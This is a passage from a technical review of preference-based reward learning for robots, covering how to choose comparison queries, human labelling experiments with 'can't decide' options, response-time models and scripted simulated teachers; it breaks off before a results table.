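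Suppose an algorithm does not know whether a person likes speed, so it gives equal probability to a speed weight of 1 and a speed weight of −1. If it shows the person two identical clips, both weights predict an even split, so either answer reduces each weight's probability from 0.5 to 0.25 before renormalization. The total falls by half, but the two weights remain equally likely. If the clips instead differ in speed by 5 and the person picks the faster one, the probability falls to 0.497 for the weight of 1 and to 0.003 for the weight of −1. The total again falls by half, but the weight is now almost certainly 1.

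Volume removal gives these two queries the same score, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that no pair can score higher than two identical clips. They suggest that volume removal worked in practice because the search for the best query usually stopped at another pair before finding this useless one.

Even when the clips differ, volume removal can produce questions that nobody can answer. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot whose owner might prefer any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. The owner can't see the difference between 4.9 and 5.1, but volume removal selects that comparison because a correct answer would halve the range of possible speeds.

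Their alternative is to select the pair with the highest mutual information, which measures how much the answer q should reduce uncertainty about the weights:

$$I(w;q) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(q \mid w)\right]$$

H is entropy. The first term is the algorithm's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the algorithm knew the person's weights, so it measures how unsure the person is likely to be. The best question is one the person can answer confidently but the algorithm cannot predict.

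In the example with weights of 1 and −1, the first term is always 1 bit. For identical clips, the second term is also 1 bit, so the answer provides no information. The information rises to 0.0018 bits at a difference of 0.1, to 0.59 bits at 2.4 and to 0.94 bits at 5. Fisher information is lower at 5 than at 2.4 because it concerns small corrections to a weight that the designer already roughly knows, whereas in this example the weight's sign is still unknown. An easy question is therefore useful for finding out which of two things somebody prefers, but not for measuring how strong the preference is.

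Entropy sampling, another common rule, selects pairs for which the current reward model predicts a nearly even split. It has no second term, so it too can select near-copies. Volume removal can avoid identical clips if the interface offers an "about equal" button, but Bıyık and colleagues still found that learning was faster with mutual information in simulation. In their user study, people also found its questions easier. Mutual information can also be used to decide when to stop. If each query carries a penalty in the same units as its information, the algorithm should stop once no query's information exceeds its penalty.

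Mutual information is only as reliable as the model of the labeller used to compute it, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. If the model treats the labeller as fully attentive, the algorithm may rate a pair with a large difference in torque as easy to judge, even though the two clips look identical to the labeller.

### Near-ties between very different trajectories

With one feature, a larger difference x makes the label more predictable, so one factor in the Fisher information rises as the other falls. Two trajectories with several features can differ greatly and still have equal returns. Labels on such a pair can show how much of one feature is worth a given amount of another, which is information about every trajectory.

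Suppose each metre per second of speed adds 2 points to a robot's return and each kilojoule of energy it uses subtracts 0.5. In run A, the robot moves at 3 metres per second and uses 10 kilojoules. In run B, it moves at 1 metre per second and uses 2 kilojoules. Both runs have a return of 1, so labellers split evenly. An algorithm that doesn't know the weights can infer from this split that an extra 2 metres per second is worth 8 kilojoules, or 4 kilojoules for each metre per second. It can then compare runs that nobody has labelled. A run at 5 metres per second that uses 30 kilojoules must be worse than one at 4 metres per second that uses 20, because the extra speed takes 10 kilojoules and is worth only 4.

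Now suppose that labellers compare run A with a near-copy that is 0.05 metres per second faster and uses 0.2 kilojoules more. The returns are again equal, so labellers still split evenly. But both feature differences are a fortieth as large as those between A and B, so each label contains 1/1,600 as much information. With 100 labels on A and B, the estimated exchange rate is 4 kilojoules with a standard error of about 0.2. With 100 on A and its near-copy, the standard error is about 8, which is too large to establish even that speed is desirable. Labellers' choices are equally unpredictable for both pairs, but the complaint that similar pairs are uninformative applies only to the near-copies.

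The even split between A and B does not determine the size of the weights. Weights of 4 and −1 would also produce it, as would two weights of zero. A second pair can determine their size. If two runs use the same energy and one is 1.2 metres per second faster, 92 per cent of labellers should prefer the faster run. That implies a speed weight of 2, and the exchange rate then gives an energy weight of −0.5 per kilojoule.

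Shen and colleagues automate this kind of choice with a rule called D-optimality. The rule adds up the Fisher information matrices for each batch of pairs and selects the batch whose total has the largest determinant. The determinant is zero if the labels leave any combination of weights undetermined. It stays at zero for any number of labels on A and B alone, but adding the speed-only pair makes it positive. Sun et al. (2025) recommend Fisher information and optimal design as a theoretical basis for choosing preference pairs in their survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*.

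The inference from A and B assumes that speed and energy are the only features that matter, and that their weights are the same everywhere. Suppose that run A is also very noisy and labellers deduct 2 points for the noise. If they still deduct 0.5 points per kilojoule, an even split now means speed is worth 3 points per metre per second, equivalent to 6 kilojoules. An algorithm with no noise feature will still infer 4 kilojoules, and will make quiet robots move too slowly. More labels on the same pair would increase the algorithm's confidence in this estimate without correcting it.

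Each feature must also differ within at least some pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated weights shrinks as one over the square root of the number of labels, but their measure of error counts only the combinations of features on which the compared items differed. If both runs in every pair use the same amount of energy, the weight on energy stays unknown no matter how many labels are collected. With neural networks, designers may not know what the features represent. Shen and colleagues use the outputs of the reward model's last hidden layer as features, and they list the need for informative features as a limitation of their method.

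### Linked comparisons

If a labeller prefers A to B and B to C, and their preferences are consistent, we can infer that they prefer A to C without asking. Sorting algorithms use this principle to rank a whole collection. A hundred recordings form 4,950 pairs, but a standard sort of n items needs only about n log₂ n comparisons, which is about 664 for a hundred recordings. The resulting ranking is global information in White and colleagues' sense, because it orders thousands of pairs that nobody compared.

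Sorting does not avoid similar pairs, though. Without further information, the labeller has to compare neighbours in the ranking directly, because no chain of other wins can establish their order. Neighbours also have the smallest differences in quality. A designer who needs only the best few recordings can skip most of these close comparisons, but not the one at the cut-off. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) explains that if pairs are chosen at random, the number of comparisons needed to find the top k of n items grows as n log n divided by the square of the gap in score between items k and k+1. Choosing pairs adaptively can reduce this number considerably.

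Knowing how the recordings relate to each other can save far more. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) treats each item as a point in a space with d known dimensions and assumes that a person prefers items closer to an unknown ideal point. Each comparison shows which of two items is closer to the ideal, which places the ideal on one side of a line or plane between them. After a few answers, the ideal must lie in a small region. When the algorithm adds another item, most of the lines between it and the earlier items miss that region, so the algorithm can work out those answers without asking.

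In two dimensions, 100 recordings can be ranked in only about 12 million ways. In principle, 24 yes-or-no answers could distinguish that many rankings, whereas 100 unrelated recordings would require at least 525. Jamieson and Nowak prove that, for n recordings in d dimensions, their algorithm needs a number of comparisons roughly proportional to d log n on average. This reduction depends on choosing each pair based on earlier answers. Comparing a random half of all possible pairs would determine the two-dimensional ranking with a probability of at most 25 per cent.

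Labelling errors increase the number of queries needed. If repeated answers to a query are independent, the algorithm can take a majority vote, but the number of repeats grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. This factor is about 1.4 for pairs with a return gap of 2.4 and about 400 for a gap of 0.1. One person may also make the same mistake every time. For such errors, Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm compares both items with others likely to lie between them and takes a vote on the results.

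They tested this version on people's judgements of the similarity of 100 sounds. Using a two-dimensional map of the sounds, the algorithm queried 14.5 per cent of the pairs and produced rankings that contradicted the human judgements on 31 per cent of pairs. But the map itself, which they had fitted to all the judgements, contradicted 23 per cent. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the map describing the sounds only approximately, or from inconsistent judgements, rather than from the missing comparisons.

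With the Bradley–Terry model, linked comparisons can show how far apart attempts are in score as well as their order, because the score differences along a chain add up. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this to score attempts by software-engineering agents. For eight attempts, it schedules 20 of the 28 possible comparisons in rounds, as in a Swiss chess tournament, and fits a score to each attempt.

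Adding gaps in this way is valid only if a single score per item can account for the labels. Xing gives an example in which it can't. Three items, A, B and C, have true values of 2, 1 and 0, but labellers notice some differences more easily than others. Suppose 60 per cent prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 88 per cent prefer B to C. The majority is right about every pair, yet if each pair has the same number of labels, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B above A, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

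Real votes also deviate, at least slightly, from what a single score per model would predict. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. About 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds formed cycles that no set of scores could reproduce, whereas sampling noise alone would produce an average of 2.5 per cent. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it may partly come from combining votes from different people on different prompts.

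Linking fails completely if the comparisons split into separate groups. Suppose labellers compare walks on flat ground only with each other, and climbs up stairs only with each other. Each group then has its own ranking and its own unknown constant. Having enough people compare one walk with one climb would connect the two scales, if they can make sense of the question and don't all give the same answer.

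Shared features can connect the groups without such a comparison. If speed has the same weight on stairs as on flat ground, labels from one setting help to score the other. But if the weights differ, the labels within each group may not reveal it. Shen and colleagues connected different prompts by comparing a response to one with a response to another, which usually made learning more efficient. Their labels came from an existing reward model, so the experiment does not show whether people can make such comparisons reliably.

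### Anchors

Comparisons determine scores only up to a constant added to every score, however well they connect the trajectories. A reference trajectory of known quality, called an anchor, can fix that constant. Suppose the owner of a walking robot decides that one recorded walk is just good enough and gives it a score of 0. If 27 per cent of labellers prefer a new recording to the anchor, its score is about −1 and the owner should reject it. If 88 per cent prefer it, its score is about 2. Any recording that a chain of comparisons connects to the anchor also gets an absolute score. An anchor would therefore let White and colleagues' imagined user, who could say only that A was better than B, also say that both were bad.

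The best anchor for measuring a recording's score is one of similar quality. The information a label gives about the score is p(1 − p), which is highest for an even split. With 100 labels, the standard error of the score is 0.2 if the anchor is equally good and about 1.2 if it is 5 points better or worse. If two clumsy falls are each compared with an expert walk, nearly every label will favor the walk, which shows that both falls are poor but hardly helps to rank them. A designer who wants accurate scores across the whole range therefore needs several anchors, from poor to excellent.

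If the owner only wants to know whether a recording is acceptable, one anchor at the threshold is enough. Recordings far from the threshold need few labels, but a recording 0.1 away from it needs 1,080 for a reliable verdict, the same as any other comparison that close.

A reference point is an anchor only if its quality has been established in advance. In a two-dimensional simulation, Shen and colleagues noticed that D-optimality often selected comparisons between many items and one "anchoring" item. That item links the others together, but nobody had established its quality beforehand. The same is true of Wang and colleagues' random reference trajectory.

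Somebody therefore has to make an absolute judgement at the start, and comparisons cannot correct it. If the owner's "just good enough" walk is 2 points below an acceptable standard, every score will be 2 points too high. The ranking will still be right, but the owner will accept some bad recordings. An anchor on flat ground also sets no standard for stairs unless comparisons or shared features connect the two. If the algorithm scores runs on features that omit noise, it may give a very loud run the same score as a quiet one and accept it, even though every labeller would have preferred the anchor.

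## Experiments with people: accuracy, indecision and time on similar pairs

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose less reliably as the returns of two trajectories get closer. Psychologists found the same pattern in other kinds of judgement long before anyone trained robots on comparisons.

### Thresholds and passing impressions

In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber asked people to compare weights and found that they noticed a difference only once it reached a certain size, which psychologists call the just-noticeable difference. Accuracy declines gradually as the weights get closer, so experimenters set this threshold by convention, often at the difference that people judge correctly 75 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 75 per cent accuracy corresponds to a gap in return of log 3, or about 1.1.

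Weber also found that the just-noticeable difference grows roughly in proportion to the magnitude of the things compared. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 needs a difference of about 4 grams at 200. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't have this property, because it uses only the difference between two returns. If people judge distance as they judge weight, they will notice an extra half metre more easily after a robot has travelled one metre than after twenty, even if the reward function gives the same credit for the extra half metre in both cases.

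In 1927, Louis Thurstone proposed an explanation for such errors, which he called the law of comparative judgement. He supposed that a person's impression of an item varies from moment to moment around a stable average, and that the person picks whichever item seems better at the time. If the impressions follow normal distributions, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}}\right)$$

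Here m is the average impression of an item, σ is how much the impression varies, ρ is the correlation between the two impressions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With equal variation and no correlation, the curve has almost the same shape as the Bradley–Terry curve.

The correlation between a viewer's impressions of two clips matters when the clips look alike. If a poor camera angle makes the robot seem slow in both, the two errors largely cancel when the viewer compares them. With σ equal to 1 and a difference of 0.5 between the averages, a viewer picks the better clip 64 per cent of the time if the impressions are independent, but 87 per cent if their correlation is 0.9. For a given difference in quality, two clips that look alike can therefore be easier to compare than two that look different. The experiments with robot clips vary the difference in quality but do not control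 separately for appearance.

### A four-legged robot and a reference video

For *DAPPER*, Kadokawa and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk in 25 postures, which combined five body heights from 29 to 61 centimetres with five tilts from −8 to 8 degrees. Participants watched a reference video of the robot walking with its body level and 45 centimetres off the ground. Two clips of other postures appeared below it, and participants chose the one closer to the reference or pressed "Can't decide". Five people answered the same 105 queries, each in a different random order.

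The researchers measured each clip's distance from the target by adding its errors in height and tilt, each as a fraction of the permitted range, and dividing the sum by √2. The gap for a pair is the difference between the two distances. Moving one clip 8 centimetres or 4 degrees further from the target adds about 0.14 to its distance, so a gap of 0.4 is nearly three such steps.

When the gap was small, around 60 per cent of the answers were "Can't decide". Indecision became rarer as the gap widened, and above 0.4 all five people chose a clip every time. When they chose, they were right more than 80 per cent of the time at every gap size, and always right above 0.3.

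Two clips can look very different and still have a small gap in this experiment. A robot crouching at 29 centimetres and one standing at 61 are both 16 centimetres from the target, so if both are level, the gap is zero. They are easy to tell apart, but "Can't decide" is the correct answer. The 60 per cent therefore includes both people who saw no difference and people who saw that the clips were equally wrong. The result supports the prediction that people hesitate between clips of similar quality, but not the stronger claim that they can't see the differences.

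### Forced choices

For *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues showed labellers pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and required them to choose one clip from each pair. They grouped the pairs by the difference in true return, collected labels on 60 queries for each difference, and calculated how often the labels matched the true reward. The labels matched less often when the difference was smaller.

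The researchers did the labelling themselves and do not state how many of the paper's five authors took part. With 60 labels, a measured match rate of 75 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and two such rates must differ by about 15 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The experiment can therefore establish a general decline but can't locate a threshold precisely.

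Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, ran a similar experiment but let labellers skip a pair. They used two tasks for a robotic arm, turning a dial and hammering a nail, and a walking task for a two-legged robot. Returns within a pair differed by 10, 100 or 300 in the arm tasks and by 1, 10 or 30 in the walking task. Labellers, again the authors, saw 20 queries at each difference over three random seeds. As the difference increased, they answered a larger share of the queries and more of their answers matched the true reward.

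### What a "can't decide" option changes

The match rate in a forced-choice experiment includes guesses, while the accuracy in the other two studies covers only the pairs that people chose to answer. So the two figures would not be comparable even if the people and clips were the same.

The figures for small gaps in the *DAPPER* experiment can illustrate this. Suppose that people decline 60 of 100 queries and get 32 of the other 40 right, an accuracy of 80 per cent. If they had to answer every query and tossed a coin whenever they were undecided, they would get another 30 right. Their accuracy would then be 62 per cent, although they would be no worse at telling the trajectories apart. It would be higher if undecided people guess correctly more than half the time.

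The "Can't decide" option can also change what a reward model learns. If all 100 queries concern the same pair and the algorithm discards the 60 undecided answers, the better clip wins 80 per cent of the remaining comparisons and the inferred gap is 1.4. If people have to guess, the better clip wins 62 per cent of all comparisons and the inferred gap is only 0.5. Counting each "Can't decide" as half a vote for each clip also gives 0.5, without the random variation that guessing adds. Discarding undecided answers therefore removes many wrong labels, but can cause the algorithm to overestimate a slight preference.

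People can skip only the pairs they feel unsure about, and they may be confident and wrong. In a further test for *CLARIFY*, Mu and colleagues used labels from people to train a simulated robot to walk. They compared their rule for choosing pairs with *OPRL*, an earlier method that uses disagreement between reward models. Each method received 100 answers or skips in each of three runs. The label counts in the table come from multiplying the reported averages.

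| | *CLARIFY* | Disagreement (*OPRL*) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of queries answered | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87.1% | 66.7% |
| Correct labels per 100 queries | 55 | 36 |
| Wrong labels per 100 queries | 8 | 18 |
| Average return of the trained robot | 421 | 266 |

With disagreement-based selection, labellers skipped almost half the pairs and got a third of the others wrong. *CLARIFY* chose pairs that people could answer more often and more accurately, and the robot trained on those answers walked better. Both methods used the same kind of reward model, so the choice of pairs is a likely cause of the improvement. But there were only three runs per method, and the authors did the labelling themselves. The paper describes no step to hide from them which method had chosen each pair. Mu and colleagues report a similar labelling advantage for *S-EPOA*, with people's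 labels matching the true reward more often on its pairs than on those chosen by three other methods. They collected 20 labels in each of three runs.

Machine labellers can also be confidently wrong. Kadokawa and colleagues repeated their robot task with GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, as the labeller, giving it three frames from each video. Because such models rarely choose "Can't decide", the researchers told it to run a statistical test on its own estimates of height and tilt, and to decline if neither differed significantly. When both clips came from a single policy, GPT-5 declined 47 per cent of the queries and got only 62 per cent of the rest right. When the clips came from separately trained policies that the algorithm predicted would be easy to tell apart, it declined 24 per cent and got 85 per cent of the rest right.

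### Accuracy by whose standard

In all three studies, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with a formula the experimenters chose, so a labeller can see both clips perfectly and still disagree with it. Suppose one of the four-legged robots is level but 8 centimetres too high, while the other is at the right height but tilted by 8 degrees. By this formula, the first is closer to the target, with a gap of 0.14. The instructions told people to consider both features but let them decide which mattered more. A labeller who cares mainly about height would reasonably pick the second robot, and that answer would count as an error.

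Such disagreements also produce lower accuracy at small gaps. For example, a labeller might see everything but deduct 5 points for a clumsy gait, which the reward function ignores. The deduction can reverse the order of two clips whose returns differ by 3, but not of two whose returns differ by 30. The labeller's accuracy will therefore rise with the gap, just as it would if small differences were hard to see. Lower accuracy at small gaps is not enough to tell whether people missed a difference or weighed it differently than the reward function does.

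The written guides for the robot tasks make this problem worse. For the walking robot, Mu and colleagues told labellers to choose the more stable clip first, then the faster or smoother one, and to consider upright posture only if the clips were still tied. A reward function that adds up scores for these qualities can favour a robot that is slightly less stable but much faster, so a labeller who follows the guide exactly will sometimes disagree with the reward function. In the guide to a running task for *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues acknowledged that labellers did not know the exact speed threshold. Outsiders might match the programmed rewards less often than the authors, who already knew the tasks.

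Experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* show how much labels can change when the reward function stays fixed. Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of routes, which they could judge by total reward or by regret, the shortfall from the best possible play.

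In the first experiment, 39 people saw each route's total reward beside it, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither number. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but the labels of those who saw one shifted significantly towards that measure. In a second experiment, with ten people in each group and 50 pairs per person, the researchers taught participants to judge by one measure or the other, and their labels again shifted. When another group learned a measure in one game and then labelled routes in a different one, the effect persisted for total reward but not for regret, perhaps because calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was tiring. Changing the wording of the question also had significant effects in some settings.

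The researchers left "can't tell" answers out of their data, so these results describe only the pairs on which people made a choice. The results suggest that some of the apparent errors in the robot studies would disappear if labellers had a better explanation of the question, but this would not help people see differences too small to notice. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could tell people exactly how the reward function weighs each feature, then show them the same pair again. Errors that remained would be mistakes of perception or attention.

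### Time

White and colleagues also say that similar pairs take longer to label, but neither their user study nor any of the three robot studies tests this. Kadokawa and colleagues report an average of about 7 seconds per answer, but do not separate close pairs from easy ones.

The better evidence comes from psychology. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that in cognitive experiments, people take longer to decide when their preference between the options is weaker. Psychologists usually explain this with the drift-diffusion model. Roger Ratcliff introduced the model in 1978, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) calls it the dominant model of choice and response time in psychology and neuroscience.

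The model treats a decision as a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. In the version that *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses, the person first spends a fixed time taking in the two options. Evidence then drifts towards the better option at a rate u, the difference in value, while random noise pushes it in both directions. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a level a, and B when it reaches −a. The probability of choosing A and the average decision time t are

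$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2au}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

For an exact tie, the average time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a gap in return of 2au, so the process that explains people's errors also predicts how long they take.

| Gap in return | Better clip wins | Decision time, compared with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 92% |
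| 2.4 | 91.7% | 69% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% |

Deciding on a near-identical pair should take about 1.4 times as long as deciding on a pair with a gap of 2.4. The difference in total labelling time is smaller, because people have to watch the clips in either case. If watching takes 2 seconds and deciding on the near-identical pair takes another 2, that pair takes only 18 per cent longer overall. But determining a feature's weight equally well takes about 176 times as many labels with near-identical pairs as with pairs at the wider gap. White and colleagues are probably right that similar pairs take longer, but the extra time matters far less than the small amount of information each label provides.

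Waiting for more evidence, as a more cautious person with a higher value of a does, does not help much either. Doubling a quadruples the time spent on a tie, but at a gap that was originally 0.1 it raises the chance of picking the better clip only from 52.5 to 55 per cent.

The model also suggests a use for response times. If c is 1 when the person chooses A and −1 when the person chooses B, the two formulas combine to give

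$$\frac{u}{a} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

An algorithm can therefore estimate strength of preference by dividing the average choice by the average decision time. Unlike choices alone, this could distinguish a gap of 10 from one of 98, because people should decide nearly ten times faster when the gap is 98. But if a tie takes 2 seconds to decide, these two decisions take about 0.4 and 0.04 seconds, and small variations in how long people take to watch the clips or press a key could hide the difference.

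Response times help least with near-ties, the pairs that worry critics. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* finds that they improve estimates considerably when preferences are strong but add little when they are weak. Near a tie, the average response time barely changes with the gap between the clips. In the table, it differs by less than 8 per cent between gaps of 0.1 and 1, although the better clip's share of choices rises by more than 20 percentage points. Even so, in simulations based on three real-world data sets, an algorithm that used response times identified the best option more reliably than one that used choices alone.

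People also take longer for reasons unrelated to their preferences, such as reading slowly or facing a complicated pair. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within similar groups, such as answers from one person. The method ranks each person's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the faster ones. In tests with simulated people who worked at different speeds, it matched the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61 to 83 per cent as much data. Shuffling the response times removed this advantage, so it did come from the times. But the study includes no response times from real people. Its language-model experiments instead used agreement between annotators as the sign of a strong preference, and its control experiments used simulated returns.

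*Preference Learning with Response Time* uses a training loss designed so that small errors in modelling response times do not bias the learned rewards. This method performed significantly better on image-preference benchmarks than methods that used only choices.

Timing could also help when labellers disagree. Those who care more about the difference should answer faster, and a vote count would miss this. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses response times to account for it. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that, in its setting, a model given only a new person's choices cannot always adapt to that person's preferences, but that adding response times removes this limitation. Both assume that each person's decisions follow the drift-diffusion model. A labeller who stopped to answer the phone would therefore appear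 to have almost no preference, and a "Can't decide" button would cut short many of the slowest decisions.

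## Simulations: what ambiguous pairs cost and which pairs to ask about

The studies of people labelling robot clips collected only hundreds of answers each, but comparing learning algorithms takes far more. In the main simulated benchmark for *CLARIFY*, Mu and colleagues ran six preference-based methods on nine tasks, with six runs of each method at two levels of labelling difficulty. If people had labelled each run separately, they would have answered about 550,000 queries, which would take more than 600 hours at four seconds each. Researchers therefore rely on scripted teachers, which answer instantly from a known reward function. They have to decide how these teachers should be imperfect, because one that always picks the clip with the higher return is a poor substitute for a person.

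### How scripted teachers fail

Besides teachers that skip pairs or record ties, Lee and colleagues' *B-Pref* includes one that reverses correct answers at random. This teacher is as likely to err when comparing a fall with a sprint as when comparing two similar falls, so its mistakes are more like pressing the wrong key than misjudging a hard question.

For *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues simulated a teacher that makes mistakes only on close pairs. It compares the returns of the whole trajectories from which the two clips come, and labels the clips at random if those returns differ by less than a fraction ε of the average return of the agent's ten latest trajectories. With ε at 0.3 and a recent average of 500, the margin is 150. Clips from trajectories with returns of 400 and 520 therefore get a random label, while returns of 400 and 560 lead to a correct one. The margin widens as the agent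 improves, a little like Weber's just-noticeable difference.

Mu and colleagues chose whole trajectories because they think people judge a policy by its overall effectiveness. But a labeller sees only the clips. Suppose a robot sprints and then falls in one trajectory, and falls and then sprints in another. The two returns are equal, so the simulated teacher picks at random, even if one clip shows the sprint and the other shows the fall. It also labels two nearly identical clips correctly if the rest of their trajectories differ enough.

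The teacher for *CLARIFY* skips a pair of clips if their returns differ by less than ε times the return of an average clip. For *DAPPER*, Kadokawa and colleagues used a simulated annotator that declines to answer when two postures are about equally far from the target. They set the margin for "about equally" at 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, based on the answers of their five human participants.

| Teacher | When it fails | What it records |
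|---|---|---|
| *B-Pref*, mistake | At random, on any pair | The worse clip |
| *B-Pref*, skip | Both returns are low | Nothing |
| *B-Pref*, equal | Clip returns are close | A tie |
| *S-EPOA* | Trajectory returns are close | A random choice |
| *CLARIFY* | Clip returns are close | A skip |
| *DAPPER* | Distances from the target are close | "Can't decide" |

Simulations with the last three teachers cannot show that people struggle with close pairs, because the researchers programmed the teachers to struggle with them. They also cannot show what makes a pair difficult. The teacher for *CLARIFY* skips two copies of the same fall, but it also skips a fast, wasteful run paired with a slow, economical one if their returns are close. A person might easily tell the two runs apart, and a recorded tie between them would show how much energy a given gain in speed is worth. None of these teachers takes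 longer over a hard pair, either.

The simulated margins are also much sharper than any in the human data. People in the *DAPPER* experiment still answered some of the closest pairs and made occasional mistakes, whereas the simulated annotator answers no pairs below its margin and makes no mistakes above it. Simulations can still measure how much a particular kind of failure harms learning, and whether an algorithm that avoids the affected pairs gains more than it loses.

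### S-EPOA: clips from different skills

An agent early in training has few behaviours to show, so its clips tend to look alike. *S-EPOA* addresses this before any labelling starts by having the robot practise a variety of skills without a task reward. At each practice run, the algorithm draws a random code z and feeds it to the policy together with the robot's state. The robot earns

$$r = \log q(s \mid z) - \log p(s)$$

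where q(s|z) estimates how often code z leads to state s, and p(s) is how often the robot reaches that state under any code. The reward is high for states that are typical of one code but rare overall. Different codes therefore come to produce different behaviours. One might make the robot hop and another make it crawl, although nobody specifies this.

Once labelling starts, a further network R predicts how much reward each skill would earn under the current reward model. The algorithm samples pairs of clips at random and gives each pair the score

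$$\left(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\right)\left(1 + V\right)$$

where V is the disagreement between reward models about which clip wins. The algorithm scales both V and the difference in R to lie between 0 and 1. Two skills with equal predicted returns and the greatest possible disagreement score 1 × 2 = 2. A pair with a difference of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.4 scores 1.8 × 1.4 = 2.52, so the algorithm would ask about it instead. A pair with the widest possible difference and no disagreement also scores only 2, because the reward models already agree on the answer. All this depends on the reward model's own predictions, which may be badly wrong after the first few labels.

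Mu and colleagues set ε to 0.3 and measured how many of the selected pairs the scripted teacher could tell apart. In a running task for a two-legged robot, the share was 24 per cent with selection by disagreement and 46 per cent with *S-EPOA*. For a four-legged robot, the difference was only 25 versus 29 per cent. The teacher labelled the remaining pairs at random. If half of those labels were wrong, then across the four tasks compared, 32 to 38 per cent of all labels were wrong with selection by disagreement, and 26 to 36 per cent with *S-EPOA*. This teacher can therefore err more often than ε, which the paper calls the error rate, would suggest.

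In most tasks, the robots trained with *S-EPOA* learned faster than those trained with four other preference-based methods. One comparison was with SURF, a method that adds artificial labels where its reward model is confident. *S-EPOA* had an average return of 444 after 500 queries and 507 after 2,000, compared with 404 and 488 for SURF. These leads are small relative to the variation between runs.

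Part of *S-EPOA*'s advantage comes from practice before labelling rather than from its choice of pairs. Mu and colleagues removed components one at a time and found that learning the skills in advance improved results substantially with either selection rule. Selecting pairs by skill improved them further. Their listed settings give *S-EPOA* 500,000 to 1 million steps of practice before the first label, compared with 9,000 for PEBBLE, which several of *S-EPOA*'s competitors build on. A fairer test would give every method the same amount of unlabelled practice.

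### CLARIFY: a map of which pairs are clear

*CLARIFY* learns from stored trajectories, so it can't produce new behaviours and has to find clear pairs among the clips it already has. It starts with a random batch of queries, some of which the teacher skips. The skipped pairs give the reward model no information about which clip is better, but they do indicate what kind of pair is hard to judge.

A neural network called an encoder turns each clip into a list of 16 numbers, which give its position on a map. One part of the encoder's training moves clips apart if the teacher could choose between them and together if it could not:

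$$L_{\text{amb}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{answered}}\lVert z_0 - z_1 \rVert + \mathbb{E}_{\text{skipped}}\lVert z_0 - z_1 \rVert$$

Here z₀ and z₁ are the positions of the two clips, and the bars denote the distance between them. This loss ignores which clip won, and Mu and colleagues found that it overfits when labels are few. They therefore added a loss that compares two answered pairs at a time. If w and w′ are the positions of the winners and l and l′ those of the losers, it is

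$$L_{\text{quad}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert w - w' \rVert + \lVert l - l' \rVert - \lVert w - l' \rVert - \lVert w' - l \rVert\right]$$

Training on it moves winners into one region of the map and losers into another. A hundred answered pairs form 4,950 combinations of two, so even a few labels provide many training examples.

White and colleagues point out that a preferred sample need not be good, which is a problem for Mu and colleagues' quadrilateral loss. Suppose a clip with a return of 2 beats one with a return of 1, and a clip with a return of 9 beats one with 8. The loss pulls the clip worth 2 towards the clip worth 9 and away from the clip worth 8. Such errors can average out when the pairs are varied. Mu and colleagues tested the loss on 1,000 numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, treating numbers less than 0.3 apart as ambiguous. In the remaining pairs, winners average about 0.77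 and losers about 0.23, and the resulting map ran smoothly from high numbers to low ones. If every pair matched clips of similar quality, winners and losers would overlap far more.

The algorithm chooses new queries by rejection sampling. It draws pairs at random and keeps some more often than others, based on the distance between their members on the map. For each distance d, it estimates the share ρ(d) of pairs that the teacher can answer. It then averages two weights, one proportional to ρ(d) − (1 − ρ(d)) where this is positive and the other proportional to ρ(d)/(1 − ρ(d)).

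Suppose that the two trajectories are near each other on the map in 60 per cent of random pairs, at a middle distance in 30 per cent and far apart in 10 per cent. Suppose also that the teacher can answer 20 per cent of the near pairs, 60 per cent of the middle pairs and 80 per cent of the far pairs. After rejection sampling, near pairs make up 8 per cent of the queries, middle pairs 47 per cent and far pairs 45 per cent. The share that the teacher can answer rises from 38 to 66 per cent, and the queries still cover all three distances. The algorithm then selects the remaining pairs on which its reward models' predictions differ most.

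The table gives results for a task in which a robotic arm turns a dial, along with the averages over all seven arm tasks in the benchmark. MR is a basic reward model. *OPRL* selects pairs by disagreement, which MR does not do. LiRE, which Choi and colleagues introduced in 2024, arranges comparisons into ranked lists that also supply labels for pairs nobody compared. The bottom row gives results for the same learning algorithm trained on the true rewards.

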